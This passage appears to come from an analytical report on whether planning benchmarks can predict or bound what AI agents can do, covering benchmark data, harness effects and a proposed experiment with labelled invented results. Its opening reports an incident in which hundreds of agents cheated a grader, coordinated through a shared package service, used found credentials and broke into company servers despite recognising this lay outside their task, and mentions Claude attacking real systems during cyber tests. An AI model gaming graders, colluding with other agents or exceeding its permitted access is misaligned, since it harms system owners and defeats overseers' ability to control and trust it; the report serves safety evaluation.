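The models supplied both the ability and the willingness to carry out the attack. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. According to OpenAI, a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the test environment, and these attempts became more common during the run.

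The 95% figure doesn't show that the research model was more dangerous than Sol. To compare them, we would also need to know how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started and how long they ran.

The environment gave the agents a reason and the means to look for another way to succeed. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other (this calculation is not in OpenAI's report). Some tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents had enough budget to keep trying for days.

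OpenAI had also given the agents access to an internal service for installing software packages. Installing packages was acceptable, but the service did not keep users' activity separate and had its own internet connection. The agents used it as a message board and as a way to reach outside systems. A review that considered only the service's intended purpose would have missed both uses. To measure the agents' capabilities, OpenAI had also given them weaker safeguards than its public models have.

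### What the agents gained by exchanging messages

The message board made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack requires two discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making both, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents succeeds is about 11%. If the agents share their discoveries, different agents can make the two, and the group is almost certain to succeed. Communication can therefore greatly increase what a group achieves without making any agent a better planner.

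METR concludes that the agents reached some milestones together that similar agents probably could not have reached alone, even with much more time. For example, some agents set up programs to report on the grader after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. An isolated agent could not have learned anything this way. Agents near the end of their budgets also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

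These examples come mainly from the effort to fool the grader, and it is less clear that the break-in itself required a group. After one agent suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials, another found working ones and later found the first way to read files on the company's servers. A different agent then found a way to run code there. A single agent might have done all of this if it were persistent enough.

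Messages affected what agents were willing to do as well as what they could do, just as favourable skill reviews changed agents' behaviour in the experiments. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. METR found that they wanted to help with the shared effort to cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents.

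The collaborating agents sometimes interfered with one another's work, and they never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied. METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful. Its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, and they expect some errors remain.

### Why an incident cannot divide the credit

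The incident shows that this combination of models, environment and communication was enough to cause harm. To find out how much each part contributed, researchers would have to run the same agents without the message board, give a weaker model the same message board, and replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones. They would need to repeat each run, because a single attack might depend on a lucky discovery.

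Nobody has published such runs, and the most important ones may no longer be possible. OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident, so METR could not question it or run it again. The Decoder reports that METR considers this kind of access necessary to investigate an incident's causes thoroughly.

A similar problem affects planned tests that change several things at once. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older security-testing agent that used Kimi K2.5 and needed a human operator with a newer, autonomous one that used Claude Opus 4.8. The paper treats the difference as a change in capability and does not attribute it to either the model or the agent's design.

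Even with perfect comparison runs, there may be no single correct way to divide responsibility for the harm. If an attack needs both a capable model and an outside connection, removing either one prevents all the harm. By that measure, each is responsible for 100% of it, and the two shares add up to 200%.

An incident can still show that a condition was necessary, even without a comparison run, if the outcome clearly could not have happened any other way. Anthropic describes three incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during cyber tests. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company running the tests had left the internet available. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. It could not have reached them if the environment had been isolated as intended, so internet access was necessary.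 But the incidents do not show whether a model worse at planning would have attacked those systems too.

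## Whether planning tests can predict or limit what an agent can do

A planning test gives a model a starting situation, a goal and a list of allowed actions, and asks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It could replace tests of whole agents only if its scores were a good enough guide to what those agents can do.

### A problem with four blocks

*PlanBench* (2022) is a commonly used collection of planning problems. In its Blocksworld problems, a model rearranges coloured blocks by picking one up from the table, putting one down, stacking one on another, or unstacking one from another. It can hold only one block at a time and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it.

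A related paper, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), gives an example in which the blue block sits on the orange block, and the orange, red and yellow blocks are on the table. The goal is to put the orange block on the blue one, and a correct plan has four steps.

1. Unstack the blue block from the orange block.
2. Put down the blue block.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the blue block.

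The model can't start with the orange block, because the blue one is on top of it. It can't skip the second step either, because it would still be holding the blue block when it tried to pick up the orange one. The problem states every rule and the full starting position, so a model that fails probably isn't missing information.

PlanBench is easy for some recent models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems in four PlanBench datasets without help. As scores approach 100%, a test becomes less useful for ranking models.

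Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems than PlanBench. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and can take over 1,000 steps. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition and gave each model one attempt at each problem, without tools. A program checked every plan. They made a second version of the problems in which random strings replaced all the names, so that the models could not rely on the meanings of words.

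| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |

When the problems used ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of them than Scorpion Maidu, a planner that had won one of the competition's main tracks. Planning programs would still help it in some domains. In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples on another planet, it solved 16 of 45 problems, while the planner LAMA solved 34. But in Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, it solved 44 and the best planner solved 31.

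### Planning tests that rank models differently

The prediction and ranking claims both depend on each model having a single planning score. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on the problems with ordinary names, but Gemini solved 49 more than DeepSeek-R1 when the names were random. An evaluator would have to decide which set of problems measures planning. Random names isolate the ability to follow formal rules, but an agent's real tools have meaningful names.

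*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks closer to an agent's work. In some tasks, the model receives a request and a list of tools and writes the complete plan, including every tool call. In others, it receives the record of an unfinished task and chooses the next one to three actions. A third group starts just after a tool has failed, when the model should switch to a substitute. A language model grades the answers.

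Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a correct complete plan in 36.5% of cases, and Qwen3-VL-235B did so in 21.8%. But after a tool failed, Qwen switched to the substitute in 77.7% of cases and Gemini in 44.3%. The groups had 1,109 and 300 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Anyone who defends the ranking claim therefore has to say in advance which test determines which model is the better planner.

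A planning score can also depend on which tools the test provides. Sun and colleagues took 150 of the complete-plan tasks and added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones.

| Model | Correct plans, original tools | Correct plans, irrelevant tools added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2% | 69.9% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were practically tied with the original tools and 14.5 points apart with the irrelevant ones. Every planning test has to offer the model some set of actions, so none can avoid this problem entirely. The effect was much smaller when models chose only their next few actions, ranging from a 6.7-point drop to a 3.7-point gain. Most agents work this way, so the drop in scores for complete plans probably overstates how much irrelevant tools would hinder them.

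### How well test scores predict success with tools

No published study appears to have compared many models' scores on a general planning test with their success using several different toolsets. The closest work predicts agents' scores from a mix of simpler tests.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of 14 models on four agent benchmarks, all run in the OpenHands harness, and on 19 cheaper tests that need no agent. These include two planning tests, PlanBench and ACPBench. For each agent benchmark, a program picked the 100 questions from the cheaper tests that best tracked the models' success on the benchmark, then fitted a formula to predict the benchmark score from them. Song and colleagues left out each model in turn, repeated both steps with the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

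| Agent benchmark | Task | Average error in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order | Questions that involve planning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% | 39 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% | 11 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fix bugs shown in images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% | 27 |
| SWT-bench | Write tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% | 56 |

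These results support the claim that tests can predict what an agent can do with a fixed harness, but the tests cover a broad set of abilities rather than just planning. For SWE-bench Verified, 65 of the chosen questions involve images, even though the agents work only with text. The program picked those questions because they separate strong models from weak ones, so they may predict agent performance by measuring general ability. Song and colleagues suggest that planning questions contributed less for this benchmark because most of the models could already answer them.

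Even with the best questions, the predictions ranked about one in six pairs of models in the wrong order. Song and colleagues caution that errors may grow for new kinds of models. They did not vary the tools available on each benchmark, so the study does not show whether the formula would still work after someone adds a skill.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of planning more directly by changing only the agent's plan. Three models each wrote plans for 200 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and carried them out. In another condition, Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan, and the model revised it before starting.

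| Model | Correct plans before revision | Correct plans after revision | Reward before revision | Reward after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 65.5% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% | 62.5% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% | 83.5% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The share of correct plans almost doubled, while the average reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The criticism used the same error categories as the grading, which probably inflates the improvement in the plans. But the agents earned more than half the possible reward even when fewer than half of their plans were correct, so they must often have recovered from a bad plan as they went along.

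*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found an even weaker connection. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's judged quality and the agent's success was never stronger than 0.181. When DeepSeek V4 planned by listing steps in sequence, its plans averaged 2.84 for quality and it completed 64% of tasks. When it planned by searching through alternatives, its plans averaged 2.53 and it completed 91%. These results suggest that scoring a written plan is a poor way to measure how well an agent will plan while it works. The DeepSeek comparison covers only one model, so it does not show whether models that plan better also do better as agents.

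### One general ability across benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

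Researchers use factor analysis or principal component analysis to measure the agreement. Both are ways to find a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences among models' scores. If scores on all the tests rose and fell together from model to model, one quantity would be enough.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half of the variance in benchmark scores to a single component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% to one factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The figures come from different tests and methods, so they don't measure exactly the same thing.

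If one general ability drives most test scores, a planning test will predict an agent's success with tools, but a mathematics test might predict it about as well. This would support the claim that planning tests predict what an agent can do, but it wouldn't show that planning is what limits the agent.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how much a general score leaves out, using 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Each configuration was a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks represent professional work or tasks with tools, and Zhu predicted each of these from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, and a version with three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average only with linear methods, not with tree-based methods, which fitted the data worse.

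The 77% figure is encouraging for an evaluator, although the eleven benchmarks always included the three other work benchmarks. Part of the agreement also arises because newer models are better at almost everything. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and this fell to 59.6% after Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date. The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to show higher correlations. A score that easily separates a 2023 model from a 2026 model may be of little use for comparing two models released in the same month.

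Epoch AI found a weaker second component, on the borderline of statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at tasks that use tools and relatively poor at vision and some advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because several Claude models score highest on it, while GPT-5 scores lowest. Epoch AI suggests that scores otherwise move together either because one deep ability may improve everything or because developers may be training many separate abilities at once to meet customer demand. If the second explanation is right, planning tests could fail to predict agents' success for a model trained mainly for one kind of work.

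*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used simple, general benchmarks to predict agents' scores. A curve fitted to weaker models accurately predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on two agent benchmarks. *APTBench* (2025), by contrast, found mostly negative correlations between five older general benchmarks and four agent benchmarks. This may be because strong models all score near the top on the older tests, so their scores differ too little to be useful for prediction.

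The general factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that its share of the variance on a set of four benchmarks fell from a peak of 92% to 64% when models trained to reason appeared. The paper links the drop to models using tools for parts of their reasoning. It covers only 39 models, so the figures are rough. If the trend is real, a general score becomes less informative as agents rely more on tools.

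### The same model in two harnesses

Planning scores can change greatly with the harness, even when the model gains no new actions. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions. It has to explore each game to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach that goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

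| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Astra's lowest score with Provider Adapter was 34 points above its highest with Standard. The difference came from what the model could remember, not from a planning program or extra information about the games.

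In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained the problem for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in its own model scoring higher, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect in its own tests of Astra.

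ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness is useful because it tests every developer's model through the same simple interface. That is a reasonable basis for comparing models, although Hardy and colleagues found that rankings can change with the harness. A test score shows that a model can do at least that well, but it is a poor estimate of the model's limit because a better harness may always raise it. An evaluator who had taken 62.7% as Astra's limit would have been wrong by 37 points.

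### What a correct plan reveals

*Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents* argues that an agent's success on a task with several parts is compatible with quite different accounts of how it planned, used its tools or retrieved information. The agent may have a reusable method for combining steps, or only a routine that works on one type of task. The paper recommends reporting a diagnostic test alongside the success rate.

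A plan with 1,000 steps may take less planning than its length suggests. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on Blocksworld problems and found that it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This routine produces the correct plan for the four-block example, and it works for hundreds of blocks without any need to compare alternatives.

An evaluator could check whether a model relies on the routine by changing one rule so that the table holds only three blocks. The red, yellow and orange blocks already fill it, so the model can't put the blue block there. It has to stack the blue block on the red or yellow one, then pick up the orange block and place it on the blue one. The plan still has four steps, but a model that knows only the routine would fail.

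Gemini also often recognised four of the eight domains when their names were random strings, so it may have used suitable methods from its training data. But recognition can't explain most of its success, because in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones.

Whether a model plans or follows a routine may not matter for predicting its scores on similar tasks, but it matters a great deal for setting an upper limit on what an agent can do, because a skill can supply a routine. A model that fails at Blocksworld might succeed after reading one sentence of advice to move all the blocks onto the table first. Its low score would then have reflected the lack of a method that anyone could write down.

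### The limit claim as an argument

For the limit claim to rule out a particular harm, something like the following five premises would have to hold.

1. The test draws out the best planning that the model can do.
2. Nothing in deployment makes the model plan better than it did in the test.
3. No tool does any of the planning.
4. No tool supplies knowledge or access that would otherwise be missing.
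5. The harm takes at least as much planning as the test problems that the model failed.

Suppose that a model fails every problem at least as hard as a 20-step puzzle, and that an attack is that hard. Suppose also that the model plans no better in deployment than in the test, and that its tools neither plan the attack for it nor make the attack simpler. Then the attack will fail. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

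**One premise is that the test draws out the model's best planning.** Sun and colleagues asked models to revise their own plans. When given a list of common error types to check for, InternVL3.5-241B raised its share of correct complete plans from 22.0% to 51.3%. Without the list, it reached only 28.7%. An evaluator who stopped at the first answer would have recorded less than half the success rate the model reached with the list. Trying more prompts, larger budgets and better harnesses makes the premise more plausible, but no number of attempts can prove that the evaluator has found the model's best result.

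A model can exceed its planning test score when it is deployed in a different harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. Larger token budgets and messages from other agents can also take a model further, as the cyber tests and the Hugging Face intrusion showed. A provider that offers a model only through its own product can hold the harness and budget constant, but the provider of an open-weight model can't, because users choose how to run it.

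The premise that **no tool does any of the planning** fails when an agent can use an external planner, and such planners still help some newer models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that GPT-5-mini's average on PlanBench rose from 76.6% to 91.6% with a system that turns problems into formal planning language. Excluding planners from the toolset may not be enough, because a model that can run code can write its own. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code in a third harness, the model wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games, including a maze solver. An evaluator would have to exclude code execution as well for the premise to hold, but most useful agents depend on it.

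**One premise is that no tool supplies missing knowledge or access.** Curated skills often supply the method or fact that a model lacked, and the network skill in the opening case supplies access. The premise holds if the deployed agent has the same tools, data and permissions as the agent in the test. The deployed agent therefore can't have a search engine unless the test included one, because a search can find a recently published procedure.

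Failing a planning test suggests that an agent can't cause a harm only if the harm takes at least as much planning as the failed problems. Many harms, such as those in the opening case and the capability-flow test, take only two or three actions, and a published script can reduce a longer attack to a single action. To show that particular harms meet the condition, an evaluator could name them and measure how much planning each one takes with a fixed set of tools.

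With all these restrictions, the argument applies only to one model, with one harness and one toolset, on a few named tasks. Testing that agent on those tasks would establish the same thing more directly. A limit based on planning tests was appealing mainly because it would cover skills nobody has written yet, and the restricted argument no longer covers them.

The EU code of practice already asks providers to consider affordances and foreseeable integrations, so a planning score could be only one part of the assessment. An unforeseeable skill that appears after release is harder to assess, because neither a planning test nor a list of expected integrations covers it.

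### Testing two skills together

A fairly small experiment could show whether a pair of skills adds something that planning scores don't predict. Researchers could run four models, two with high planning scores and two with low ones, in the same harness. Each model would attempt 50 tasks three times in each of four conditions: with neither skill, with skill A only, with skill B only, and with both. That makes 2,400 runs. The tasks could be harmless copies of harmful ones, such as sending a dummy file to a test server, so that refusals would not hide what the models can do.

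These are invented results for one of the models with a low planning score.

| Condition | Runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 150 | 10% |
| Skill A | 150 | 15% |
| Skill B | 150 | 12% |
| Both skills | 150 | 45% |

Skill A adds 5 points alone and skill B adds 2. If the effects simply added up, the model would pass 17% of runs with both skills. It passes 45%, so the interaction is 28 points:

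interaction = both − A − B + neither = 45 − 15 − 12 + 10 = 28

If the runs are independent, the variance of each pass rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/150. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the four variances, or 6.2 points, so the 95% interval is about 28 ± 12 points. If each task counted only once, as in the stricter calculation for SkillsBench, the standard error would be 10.7 points and the interval 28 ± 21 points, which still excludes zero.

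The interaction also appears when effects are measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. If they added up on that scale, the expected pass rate with both skills would be 18%, still far below 45%. On a scale that removed the interaction, the rise from 10% to 12% would have to be almost as large as the rise from 15% to 45%.

The researchers would need to write down further predictions before the runs, because an interaction alone would not refute any of the three claims. Defenders of the limit claim would state a ceiling for each planning score. If they had set 25% for this model, its 45% pass rate with both skills would clearly exceed it. To test the prediction claim, the researchers would compare the two models with low planning scores. If the other model passed only 20% of runs with both skills, the gap of 25 ± 10 points would count against the claim, especially if a second round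 of runs repeated it. To test the ranking claim, they would check whether a model with a low planning score reliably beats one with a high score in any condition.

Two more conditions, of 600 runs each, would help explain the results. The first would give the models two unrelated skills, to check whether extra prompt text changes their behaviour. The second would give them a written plan but neither skill. If the plan alone raised the pass rate from 10% to about 45%, the skills probably helped mainly by supplying a plan. If it made little difference, the skills probably supplied knowledge, access or reliable execution.

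Researchers using this design would miss smaller effects. For one model, an interaction of 10 points would have a 95% interval of about 10 ± 12 points, so they could not distinguish it from zero. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

### The number of combinations

The 651 skills that passed the ClawHub scan by Wang and colleagues form 211,575 pairs and about 45.8 million groups of three. Researchers could reuse the results for single skills across many pairs, but each pair would still need its own 150 runs per model with both skills installed. With four models, testing every pair would take about 127 million runs, and testing every group of three would take more than 27 billion.

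So many tests would also produce many false alarms. Even if no two skills interacted, an ordinary 95% interval would wrongly indicate a positive interaction for about 2.5% of pairs, or roughly 5,300 pairs per model. Researchers would have to retest the pairs that appeared to interact or require much stronger evidence for each one.

Testing a random sample takes less work but supports a weaker conclusion. If researchers tested 300 random pairs and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs are dangerous. With these 651 skills, about 2,100 pairs could still be dangerous.
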